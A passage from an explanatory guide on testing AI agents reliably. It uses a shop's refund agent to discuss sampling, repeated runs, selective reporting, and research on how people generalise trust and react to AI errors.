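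A few repeats are useful even when the aim is an overall score. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a fixed list of 880 coding tasks, with five runs planned for each but enough resources for only 1,100 runs in total. One run per task may give the right score, but it can't show whether the other four runs would have agreed. They run every task once and a random quarter of the tasks a second time, then use the number of disagreements to set the width of the interval for the score. When they replayed recorded results from a coding test, this usually gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction in width of 31%.

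A tester who mainly wants to find high-impact failures should put more runs where failures have already appeared. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), a method that did this with 50 trials found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that a tester with perfect foresight could have found. Spreading the trials evenly found 25%. But the share of failures in such a search is a poor guide to the success rate, because the tester was deliberately looking for failures.

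### Rewording the request

Customers don't all ask for a refund in the same words, and some systems are very sensitive to wording. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes agents left to direct themselves in simulated public services. In an education scenario, one model's output included a statement that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt. Among rewordings with the same meaning, one brought that rate to 0% and another to 100%. In Messing's exam, by contrast, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Rabanser and colleagues tried five paraphrases of each task and found that sensitivity varied substantially between models, with modest improvement in the newest ones.

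The manager should vary only the wording she doesn't control. The agent's standing instructions will be the same for every customer, so she should test with the instructions she plans to use and keep them fixed. Customers' messages will vary, so she should use messages from real customers, with the spelling mistakes left in. If she is testing an assistant for staff who will each write their own requests, she needs requests from several of them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on planning such tests, stresses that choosing which wordings count as acceptable is a substantive decision rather than a technical one.

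If she runs a request twice with different wordings and gets different results, she can't tell whether the wording or chance caused the difference. To find out, she would have to run each wording several times. She doesn't need to know this to estimate an overall success rate, because both will affect the results when real customers write in.

Changing a task's environment may affect an agent's reliability more than rewording its instructions. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave agents instructions that had been paraphrased, translated into another language and back, or padded with irrelevant text. They also changed the tasks' environments, for example by moving the description of a software fault into a separate issue tracker or reordering the columns of a database. Agents that handled the rewording often failed when the structure of the task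 changed. A new returns form could therefore be a better reason to retest than an unusually worded customer request.

### Taking tasks from real use

All the arithmetic above assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the ones the agent will face. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a test's questions as drawn from a much larger unseen population. The manager has something close to that population in her files, so she can number last month's refund requests and pick 20 with a random number generator. If the work is new and has no records, she can use the next 20 requests that arrive, including the routine ones.

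People who test an AI system informally tend to try a riddle, a question from their own field, or something the last model got wrong. These can be revealing, but they can't be used to estimate the system's success rate on refunds. Published tests have the same weakness. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known safety tests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real messages from users. Those tests imitate people with bad intentions, so some difference is expected. But unless there is reason to think the test prompts are like the real ones, a test with no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

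A model may also have seen a public puzzle and its answer during training. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a popular coding test in February 2026. An audit had found serious faults in 59% of the 138 problems it examined, and there was evidence that models had memorised solutions. Vrdoljak and colleagues had engineers write new tasks instead, and kept 100 that were difficult for current models. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67%. It could score much higher on a typical week's programming, because these tasks were selected for difficulty.

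Random sampling can miss rare but important cases. If one request in ten is a damage claim, a random sample of 20 requests will contain none about 12% of the time. The manager can instead draw 14 simple returns and six damage claims, and weight the results by how common each type is. If the agent gets all 14 returns right but only three of the six claims, its estimated success rate is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. The raw count of 17 out of 20 would give 85%, which is too low because damage claims are overrepresented in the sample.

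### How selection spoils the evidence

A good sample of tasks doesn't help if the tester keeps only some of the results. Demonstrations are the most obvious example. Suppose a vendor films an agent attempting a task five times and shows only the best attempt. If the agent has a 30% success rate, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An agent with a 95% success rate would almost always succeed at least once too, so the buyer learns very little from seeing a success, which is only 1.2 times as likely with the better agent. If the vendor had committed to showing a single attempt, a success would have been 3.2 times as likely with the better agent. The buyer should ask how many attempts the vendor made and how all of them turned out.

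Stopping at the first success can also mislead readers about reliability. A tester who tries until the agent gets it right and then reports "it can do this" may be telling the truth, but the report doesn't show how often the agent succeeds on a single try. *VRL-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents learn from earlier failures, stops at the first success by design and openly reports the share of tasks solved within a set number of trials. That measure is sensible for a programmer who can check each attempt and discard the bad ones, but it would mislead a shop whose agent pays out money before anyone can check the attempt.

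Stopping after a lucky streak is a less obvious problem. An agent with a 50% success rate will succeed on all five runs of a planned five-run test about 3% of the time. But suppose the manager allows up to 20 runs and stops as soon as five in a row succeed. The same agent will now produce such a streak about 25% of the time. If she remembers only the streak, she will greatly overestimate the agent's reliability.

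Testers also discard failures that they blame on the prompt. Sometimes they are right, but they rarely look for faults in the prompts that worked. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time on a request, and the manager rewords and reruns the request after each failure, counting only the second result. The measured success rate will average 91% even if the rewording makes no difference. If an instruction really was unclear, she should correct it and start the count again. A failure caused by a customer's unclear message should stay in the count, because customers will keep sending such messages.

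### A protocol for 20 runs

The following plan suits someone who wants to know how well an agent will do on a varied stream of work but doesn't yet know how consistent the agent is.

1. Define success before the first run. For a refund, this might mean that the agent pays the correct amount or correctly refuses, gives the customer the right reason, and changes no other order. Timeouts and abandoned runs count as failures. The manager should also write down what she will do with the result, for example that a clerk will go on approving every refund if more than one task fails.

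2. Draw 16 tasks at random from real requests and work out the correct outcome of each. Answer keys need checking too. Rabanser and colleagues had to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a widely used customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Vrdoljak and colleagues checked that their graders gave full marks to a known correct solution and none to an untouched project, which is easy to imitate.

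3. Pick four of the 16 at random to run twice, which makes 20 runs. This is the same proportion of repeats that Cheng and colleagues used. In the earlier example it raises the standard error only from about 10 points to 11. The manager should choose the four before she sees any results, reset the order records before each run, and spread the runs over several days, so that one slow afternoon doesn't affect them all.

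4. Log every run, including the ones that went wrong for a silly reason. The log needs the date, the model's version and settings, the standing instructions, the customer's message, the agent's steps and the result. If the tester nudges the agent through a long conversation until it succeeds, that is one run, however many messages it took.

5. Average the two results for each repeated task, and then average over the 16 tasks so that each has equal weight. Report the number of tasks along with the number of runs. If the agent gave different results on any of the four pairs, the manager has found an unstable task and should run it several more times, keeping those extra runs out of the score. Four matching pairs are only mildly reassuring, because an agent whose pairs disagreed half the time would still produce them about once in 16 tests.

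6. Repeat the test after any change of model, using the same tasks. Miller recommends comparing models on the same questions, because this removes much of the variation in difficulty. Some results will change anyway. When *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reran 100 tasks with the same prompts at temperature zero, the number of successes rose from 88 to 91, but 15 individual results had changed, nine for the better and six for the worse. The manager should therefore look at the direction of the changes. If an update makes no difference, a changed result is equally likely to go either way, so five changes that were all from success to failure would be a bad sign, with a probability of about 3%. If she has adjusted the agent's instructions to fix failures in the old tasks, she also needs a fresh sample, because the agent now has an advantage on the old ones.

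## How people generalise from one task to another

Most users decide what to give an AI system by watching it do one or two tasks and guessing what else it can do, rather than by testing it on a random sample. If the refund agent handles a complicated return with three items and a discount code, the manager may assume that it can handle a simple one, and perhaps that it can also write to the supplier about faulty stock. With a human clerk, she would almost certainly be right about the simple return and might well be right about the letter. Several experiments since 2023 have measured how people make such guesses about AI systems and where the guesses go wrong.

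### What one answer does to beliefs about another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan use the term *human generalisation function* for the rule by which people who have seen a system answer one question judge whether it will answer another correctly. To measure it, they showed participants a question and asked how likely a language model was to get it right. They then showed participants a model's answer to a different question and asked them to estimate again for the first. The difference between the two estimates is the effect of seeing that answer. The survey did not name a particular model.

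The questions came from two collections that developers use to test models, with 16,347 questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and metabolism to working out who has swapped places in a football team. In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most answers did not change people's estimates. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. They ended with 18,972 examples.

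People's guesses followed common patterns. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the model's answer was right. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 0.46 chance of a change in belief after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures may be too high for ordinary pairs, because the survey deliberately collected pairs that changed beliefs. However, the survey responses showed the same gap between wrong and right answers.

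The apparent difficulty of a question seems to matter too. BERT predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colour would rarely change people's beliefs about how an AI system would do on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would change them more often. One participant explained a change of mind by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

This way of reasoning works better for judging people than for judging language models. In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues told participants that the answers came from either people or AI systems, but not which. Participants' confidence better predicted whether the next answer was correct when a person had given both answers. Because participants did not know whose answers they were judging, they probably reasoned in much the same way about people and AI systems. The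 test used only 585 pairs and human answers from 15 people.

### How a better model can do worse in use

These guesses matter because they determine which questions a model gets. An ordinary test fixes the questions in advance. If one model gets everything right that a second model does, and more besides, it cannot score lower. Vafa and colleagues instead define a model's *human-deployed performance* as

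Σ_x h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where f is the model, t is 1 if its answer to question x is right and 0 if it is wrong, and h(x | f) is the share of x among the questions that people choose to give this model. Because h depends on the model, the better model can now score lower.

In the paper's example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user may soon see the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, so that all its answers are right. If she sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem, she may conclude that it can do any mathematics. If she then gives it 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets 200 of the 300 right, or 67%, even though it can do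 everything the first model can.

The stronger model has also given her 100 right answers that she could not have had from the weaker one, so she is worse off with it only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the two models are equally useful to her.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal is possible for any such pair of models, as long as the better one makes some errors and the weaker one gets something right. Their proof uses a hypothetical case in which people give the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. It doesn't establish how often reversals happen.

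To look for the problem in real systems, they tested eight models on 500 random pairs of questions. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, each pair scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The score is high when people are confident about right answers and doubtful about wrong ones. The weight α determines how much the wrong answers count. A user with that weight should rely on the model only if her belief is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50% and α = 99 to one of 99%. These are the scores for four of the eight models, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

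| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, which does the most harm where errors have serious consequences.

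The evidence for this is thin. At the 99% threshold, all eight models score between 0.379 and 0.392, a narrow range for a test with 500 pairs. The score at that threshold mostly reflects how much people doubt the answers a model gets wrong, and the figures imply that people would have given any of these models a roughly 60% chance of answering such questions correctly. Someone who required 99% confidence would seldom have used any of them. Vafa and colleagues also simulated the beliefs, using BERT to estimate what people would have thought after seeing a single answer. Newer models have long since replaced all eight.

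The argument about mathematics does not depend on those scores, and the survey found real cases of the same kind. Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle but not in an almost identical one. In each case, participants who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

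### Expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard

Someone who has seen a model do advanced mathematics may assume that it can do simpler mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that this assumption comes from *human projection*, the expectation that the same tasks will be easy or hard for an AI as for people.

Their account starts with what they call the ability model. Someone judging a student's work imagines that the student has a single level of ability and that each problem has a level of difficulty. Success becomes more likely as ability rises and less likely as difficulty rises. Suppose a strong and a weak student have these chances of solving two problems:

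| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 90% | 50% |
| Weak student | 50% | 10% |

The strong student is five times as likely as the weak one to solve the hard problem, but only 1.8 times as likely to solve the easy one. A success on the hard problem is therefore much better evidence of ability. The weak student is five times as likely as the strong one to fail the easy problem, but only 1.8 times as likely to fail the hard one, so failing the easy problem damages a student's reputation more.

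This is sound reasoning about students, and the organisers of most large school tests use statistical models of this kind. The trouble comes from applying the human scale of difficulty to an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI as

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ, the degree of projection, runs from 0 to 1.

They tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong in an online test. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest.

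Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person had done on ten problems, and another 911 to predict how ChatGPT had done, with small payments for accuracy. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, compared with 85% and 30% for a person. They expected difficulty to affect ChatGPT about half as much as it affects people, but difficulty had no effect on ChatGPT's performance. As a result, they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

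In the next part, participants predicted the result on a hard problem, saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on another problem, and then revised their prediction. The estimated effects imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised confidence in ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered that confidence by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. The ability model predicts both effects.

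Some of this is reasonable, because someone who has never seen ChatGPT's results has few better guides to how well it will do on a problem than how difficult people find that problem. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people rely on projection when they have little other information. Projection was a poor guide to ChatGPT's performance on these problems, but it may be a better one for other systems.

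### Human-like presentation and all-or-nothing delegation

People who think of an AI as having one level of ability will tend to delegate everything to it or nothing. If the AI does better than a human at one kind of task, they conclude that it is more able and expect it to do better at the other kinds too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, a user who projects fully never settles on giving the AI only one of two kinds of task, even when this would be most profitable.

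They tested a version of this with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best plan is therefore to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. Participants made 60 delegation decisions, 30 for each colour, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who would do ten more problems of each colour. On average, the best plan would yield 14.4 successes out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people.

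One group was introduced to the AI as "Morgan". It had a human-like logo, its sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described what it did in the active voice. The other group was introduced to a "black box", which the instructions described without any reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34% ended up giving the AI all the problems, compared with 15% in the black box group. The Morgan group was also less likely to choose the best plan (55%, compared with 73%).

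These groups were small, with 59 and 58 people. In an earlier sample of 150 and 159 people, full delegation to the black box was also less common, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for better decisions comes from only 117 people.

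It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from projection. The black-box presentation lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which could reduce full delegation without changing how they generalise. But the difference between the groups stayed at about 20 percentage points when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those initial expectations. They also found that people who expected Morgan to do well on one colour tended to expect it to do well on the other, while for the black box this link had disappeared by the end of the experiment. Both results support the projection account. However, the two presentations differed in name, logo, animation and wording, so a designer can't conclude that removing a chatbot's name would be enough to produce the effect.

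### Errors that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also looked for projection outside the laboratory, with a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as a discussion of the best baby food brands, but it is a much less strange mistake because a person might also misunderstand the question that way.

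The researchers picked five pairs of answers from real conversations. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, but one answer was a reasonable misunderstanding and the other was a strange one. Parents had rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person was to make the same mistake. Another 905 current or expecting parents then saw three good answers followed by two failures. About half saw two reasonable failures, and the rest saw two strange ones.

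The drop in confidence in the chatbot was 80% larger after strange errors than after reasonable ones. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a list of parenting articles. Of those who saw reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of everyone in the reasonable-error group and 1.3% of everyone in the strange-error group used it. These are only about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choice of link.

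Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents read too much into the strange errors. Dewey's software measures the similarity of two texts differently from how people do, and users rated a large majority of its answers as very useful. This shows that parents who turned away missed a good source of advice, but strange errors may still be informative about chatbots in general. A parent who cannot predict what a chatbot will misunderstand has some reason to prefer the articles. However, strange errors are easier to catch than plausible ones. Anyone can see that a paragraph about baby food does not answer a question about car seats.

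### A study in which the place of the errors mattered little

If people judge an AI by human standards of difficulty, its errors on easy tasks should reduce their reliance on it more than its errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults and found no clear difference.

Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to a seven-box diagram with a fork in it. They saw it fail one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves and earning $0.50 for each success. The software drew a price at random, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if their bid was at least as high. This rule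 gave them a reason to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

Seeing more errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If people cared only about the expected money, those bids imply that they put the tool's chance of success at 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool's success rate in the demonstration had been 90%, 70% and 50%, so people reacted to the number of errors, but not strongly. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made less difference. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.161).

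This does not rule out a modest effect. The standard error of the difference was about one cent, so the results are compatible with a true gap of up to about three cents, which is as large as the effect of seeing two more errors. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect gaps of about five cents.

Even people who project human difficulty onto the AI may rate the two tools similarly, because each participant saw a fixed number of failures. A tool that failed on the easy diagrams had therefore succeeded on the hard ones. In the example of the two students, failing the easy problem points to the weak student by five to one, and solving the hard problem points to the strong student by five to one, so the two results cancel out. Solving the easy problem and failing the hard one also cancel out, at 1.8 to one each. Someone who applied the ability model consistently could therefore rate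 the two tools equally. In the Rasch model, the simplest model used to score school tests, the ratings would be exactly equal because the estimate of ability depends only on the number of right answers. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment on beliefs, participants saw only one outcome before revising their estimate, and in the parenting study everyone saw the same three successes, so nothing offset the effect of an easy or strange error.

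The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to, but the studies also differ in other ways that could matter:

- **Beliefs and behaviour.** Before and after the experiment, participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". On this measure, errors on easy diagrams did have a significantly worse effect (p = 0.036). People may think less of a tool without bidding less for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the parents' choice of link was also behaviour.

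- **The type of task.** A seven-box diagram takes a person longer than a three-box one but needs no special talent, so failing the simpler diagram may seem less damning than failing a child's sum. The pattern was also easy to spot, because the demonstration ran in order of difficulty. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the average bid would hide this.

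- **Incentives.** A low bid could cost a participant the chance of a reward. The parents were choosing between two free links, so a slight dislike of the chatbot could decide the matter.

- **Date.** Dreyfuss and Raux collected their data in 2023 and 2024. Anthis and colleagues published in 2026, by when more people may have learned that AI systems can fail at simple things. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never followed news and other material about AI bid significantly less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, while other participants did not. That fits the explanation, but it was one of many comparisons, and this group may differ from the others in other respects.

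Anthis and colleagues suggest a further experiment that varies both which tasks the AI gets wrong and how easy the pattern of errors is to notice. That would show whether people object to an AI whose errors follow a different pattern from a human's, or only to one whose errors they can't predict.

### One impression for many abilities

People may use one general-purpose assistant to check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about a photograph. They only partly form a separate opinion of it for each kind of task, though ideally they would do so fully.

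In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds then saw the true scores. For the AI systems, Kelly and colleagues chose language models that were about as accurate in each topic as the people in the comparison.

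Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Seeing the scores removed most of this difference. But even by the last of the 16 sets, participants rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, the family of models on which the ability model is based. Each estimated score depends on the difference between the ability that the participant attributes to the AI or person and the difficulty she attributes to the questions. A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted the estimates better than a version with only one, so participants did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than another person's. The true scores didn't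 justify this expectation, since the AI systems varied between topics about as much as the people did.

Generalising from one topic to another can mislead people, as it did with the less accurate AI systems. After seeing the first round of scores for these systems, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low on average. By the last round they had seen the AI's scores on 36 questions in each topic, yet their estimates still clustered around its overall average. The study used only trivia questions and language models from 2022 or earlier. Its findings about what people expect of an AI may become outdated sooner than those about how they judge one.

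In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured how much of their impression of an AI people carry from one task to the next. The 240 participants found errors in sentences, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten trials of each task and the tasks in varying order. On each trial, they either answered themselves or let an AI assistant do it, then saw the correct answer. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

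Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. For example, someone who finished the picture questions expecting 85% accuracy would start the grammar task with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher than someone who finished them expecting 55%. Within each task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies.

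These beliefs affected whether people delegated questions to the assistant. The estimates of Biswas and colleagues imply that a 10-point rise in belief increased the odds of delegating the next question by nearly a fifth. Among participants with the same beliefs about the assistant, those who were more confident in their own ability delegated less.

Some of the carry-over could come from personality, since trusting people may expect more of the assistant in every task. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation started with beliefs that were about 8 points higher. But Biswas and colleagues found that the assistant's actual accuracy in one task also predicted people's starting beliefs in the next. Personality can't easily explain that, because every participant saw all three levels of accuracy and the order varied.

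Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because, in their view, a rational user would start afresh with each task. This seems too strict. If the same system does all three tasks, its success at one is at least weak evidence about the others, unless the user already knows that the abilities are unrelated. The mistake is to carry over too much, or to keep the old impression after seeing results from the new task. How much carry-over misleads people in practice also depends on how much real assistants' accuracy varies between tasks. The study can't show this, because its accuracy levels were scripted and the assistant was always worst at grammar.

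### What one task can tell a user about another

People often generalise from one task to another by how hard the two look. It is safer to consider what both tasks require of the system. When the refund agent refused the kettle return, it applied the time limit for sale items to an ordinary item. The manager should therefore doubt the agent on any request where it has to choose between time limits, even if the request is otherwise simple. The error is much weaker evidence that the agent can't find an order or write a polite reply. If the agent can't count the letters in a word, a weakness that Anthis and colleagues mention in AI systems, that is a poor reason to stop it from handling refunds.

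Successes carry over best to tasks that differ only in unimportant details, such as whether the item being returned is a toaster or a kettle. Even then, the manager should try a few variants, because Llama-2 solved one football puzzle and failed a nearly identical one. A success on a hard task is useful evidence of what the agent can do, but it doesn't show that the agent can do everything a person would find easier.

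The manager's general impression of the agent is a reasonable starting point for a task she hasn't tried, if she gives it little weight. Suppose the agent has handled 18 of 20 simple returns correctly and she is about to try it on damage claims. If she treats the old record as fully relevant, she starts from Beta(18, 2), and if the agent then fails two of its first three claims, her estimate falls only from 90% to 83%. If she gives the old record the weight of two runs, she starts from Beta(1.8, 0.2), which also has a mean of 90%, but the same three results lower her estimate to 56%, so she finds out sooner that damage claims are a problem.

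The manager should test an AI agent on the task she needs done, not on one that seems harder. She could save time with a new clerk by setting one difficult case and assuming the clerk can handle the simple ones. But if an agent succeeds on five returns with several items and a discount code, that is evidence about returns of that kind, so she still has to test it on single-item returns. She should also keep a separate count for each kind of request, and start a new one when the agent takes on a new job. Until that count is large enough for the stakes, a clerk should check the agent's work on the new job, however well it has done on the old one.

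## How a few successes or failures lead to too much or too little trust

Suppose a thousand shops each try the same refund agent ten times, and the agent fails on 5% of their requests. On average, 599 of the shops will see no failures, 315 will see one, and 86 will see two or more. If each shop takes its results at face value, about 60% of them will think the agent is flawless. The other 40% will think it fails at least 10% of the time, at least double the true rate. None of them will get the right figure, because the failure rate in ten runs is always a multiple of 10%.

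The shops' results differ only by luck, but how far off the managers' estimates are depends on how they reason. Suppose each manager knew that similar agents fail about 5% of the time, and weighted this knowledge as 20 earlier runs by starting from a Beta(19, 1) prior. She would then estimate the failure rate at 3.3% after ten clean runs, 6.7% after one failure in ten and 10% after two. More than nine in ten managers would be within two percentage points of the true rate.

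More trials will usually make up for an unlucky sample, but they may not correct a mistake in reasoning. Psychologists have found several such mistakes in how people learn from short runs of outcomes. Many of their experiments used gambles or statistical forecasts, so the findings are only a rough guide to how people judge AI agents.

### Expecting a few runs to be typical

People tend to expect a small sample to resemble its source much more closely than it does. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error in 1971 and called it belief in the law of small numbers. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin call the name sardonic, since the real law, the law of large numbers, implies a close resemblance only when the sample is large.

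Tversky and Kahneman asked 84 people at meetings of research psychologists about an experiment on 20 subjects that had given a statistically significant result, with a test score (z) of 2.23. Each person estimated the chance that a repeat with ten subjects would be significant on its own, by a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%. A more reasonable answer is 48%, because halving the number of subjects lowers the expected score to 2.23/√2, or about 1.58, which is just below the 1.645 needed for significance. Only nine of the 84 answered between 40% and 60%, although research psychologists use statistics in their work.

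A simple model shows how this belief distorts a user's judgement of an agent. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the agent succeeds 90% of the time or 70% of the time, and it then passes five trials in a row. The better agent would do this 59% of the time and the worse one 17% of the time, so the odds favour the better agent by 3.5 to 1. But if she imagines that every ten runs must contain exactly the right number of failures, like cards dealt from a pack of ten, she will put those chances at 50% and 8%, which gives odds of 6 to 1. Her belief that she has the better agent will then rise to 86%, when it should rise only to 78%.

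The same belief can also make her overestimate the chance of failure. After the 90% agent succeeds four times, her imaginary pack has five successes and one failure left, so she thinks the next run has a 17% chance of failing, when the true chance is still 10%.

### Rare failures, described and experienced

The manager can pay a clerk to check every refund, which is a small, certain cost, or skip the checks and occasionally lose a lot. Her choice may depend on whether she read the agent's failure rate or learned it by watching the agent.

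Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between two options. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each one as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, before choosing one to play for real money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, with the gamble slightly worse on average. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

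An earlier experiment by Barron and Erev (2003) found a similar gap when people made the same choice repeatedly and saw the result each time. They chose between a certain gain of 3 and an 80% chance of gaining 4. According to Hertwig and colleagues, 63% of participants chose the gamble, compared with 20% in a study by Kahneman and Tversky in which people read the odds. In both experiments, people who learned from experience acted as if the unlikely outcome mattered less than it did.

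Much of this is luck. The students who clicked did so a median of 15 times per problem, split between two buttons, so many rarely or never saw the unlikely outcome. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as its odds implied.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, separated three possible causes. People may see an unrepresentative sample, misjudge how often an event occurred in it, or judge the frequency correctly but give it too little weight. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the students' choices, unrepresentative samples explained nearly all of the effect. They also asked 46 other students to estimate the probabilities after sampling, and the typical estimate was within about 6 percentage points of the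 frequency the student had seen.

However, luck doesn't seem to fully explain why people choose differently after reading the odds than after learning them from experience. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when the samples matched the true odds almost exactly.

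Experience can also override odds that people have read. In an experiment that Erev describes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, participants knew they were choosing between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first, 49% took the gamble. After five rounds of seeing the results, 65% did. Erev points out that most samples of 13 or fewer don't include an event with a 1-in-20 chance. By the same calculation, most people who try an agent that fails 1% of the time will see no failure in their first 68 runs.

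*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), which compared language models with people, includes the choice closest to skipping a check. One option always gave 0 points. The other gained 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise, so it lost points on average. The human participants chose this option in 71% of 100 rounds. They saw the results of both options in every round, including about ten large losses, so a lack of bad outcomes can't explain their choices.

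Only a third of the participants who had just gambled and lost 10 points switched away in the next round. Participants' willingness to gamble peaked three rounds after a loss and then declined. If users of agents behave similarly, they won't necessarily check most carefully in the weeks after an expensive mistake.

### Losing confidence after seeing an error

Experiments on computer forecasts have found that people react too strongly to errors. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done on their course. They chose whether to base ten paid predictions on their own judgement or on a statistical model, and earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's true rank. Before choosing, some participants saw the model's results for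 15 other students, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither.

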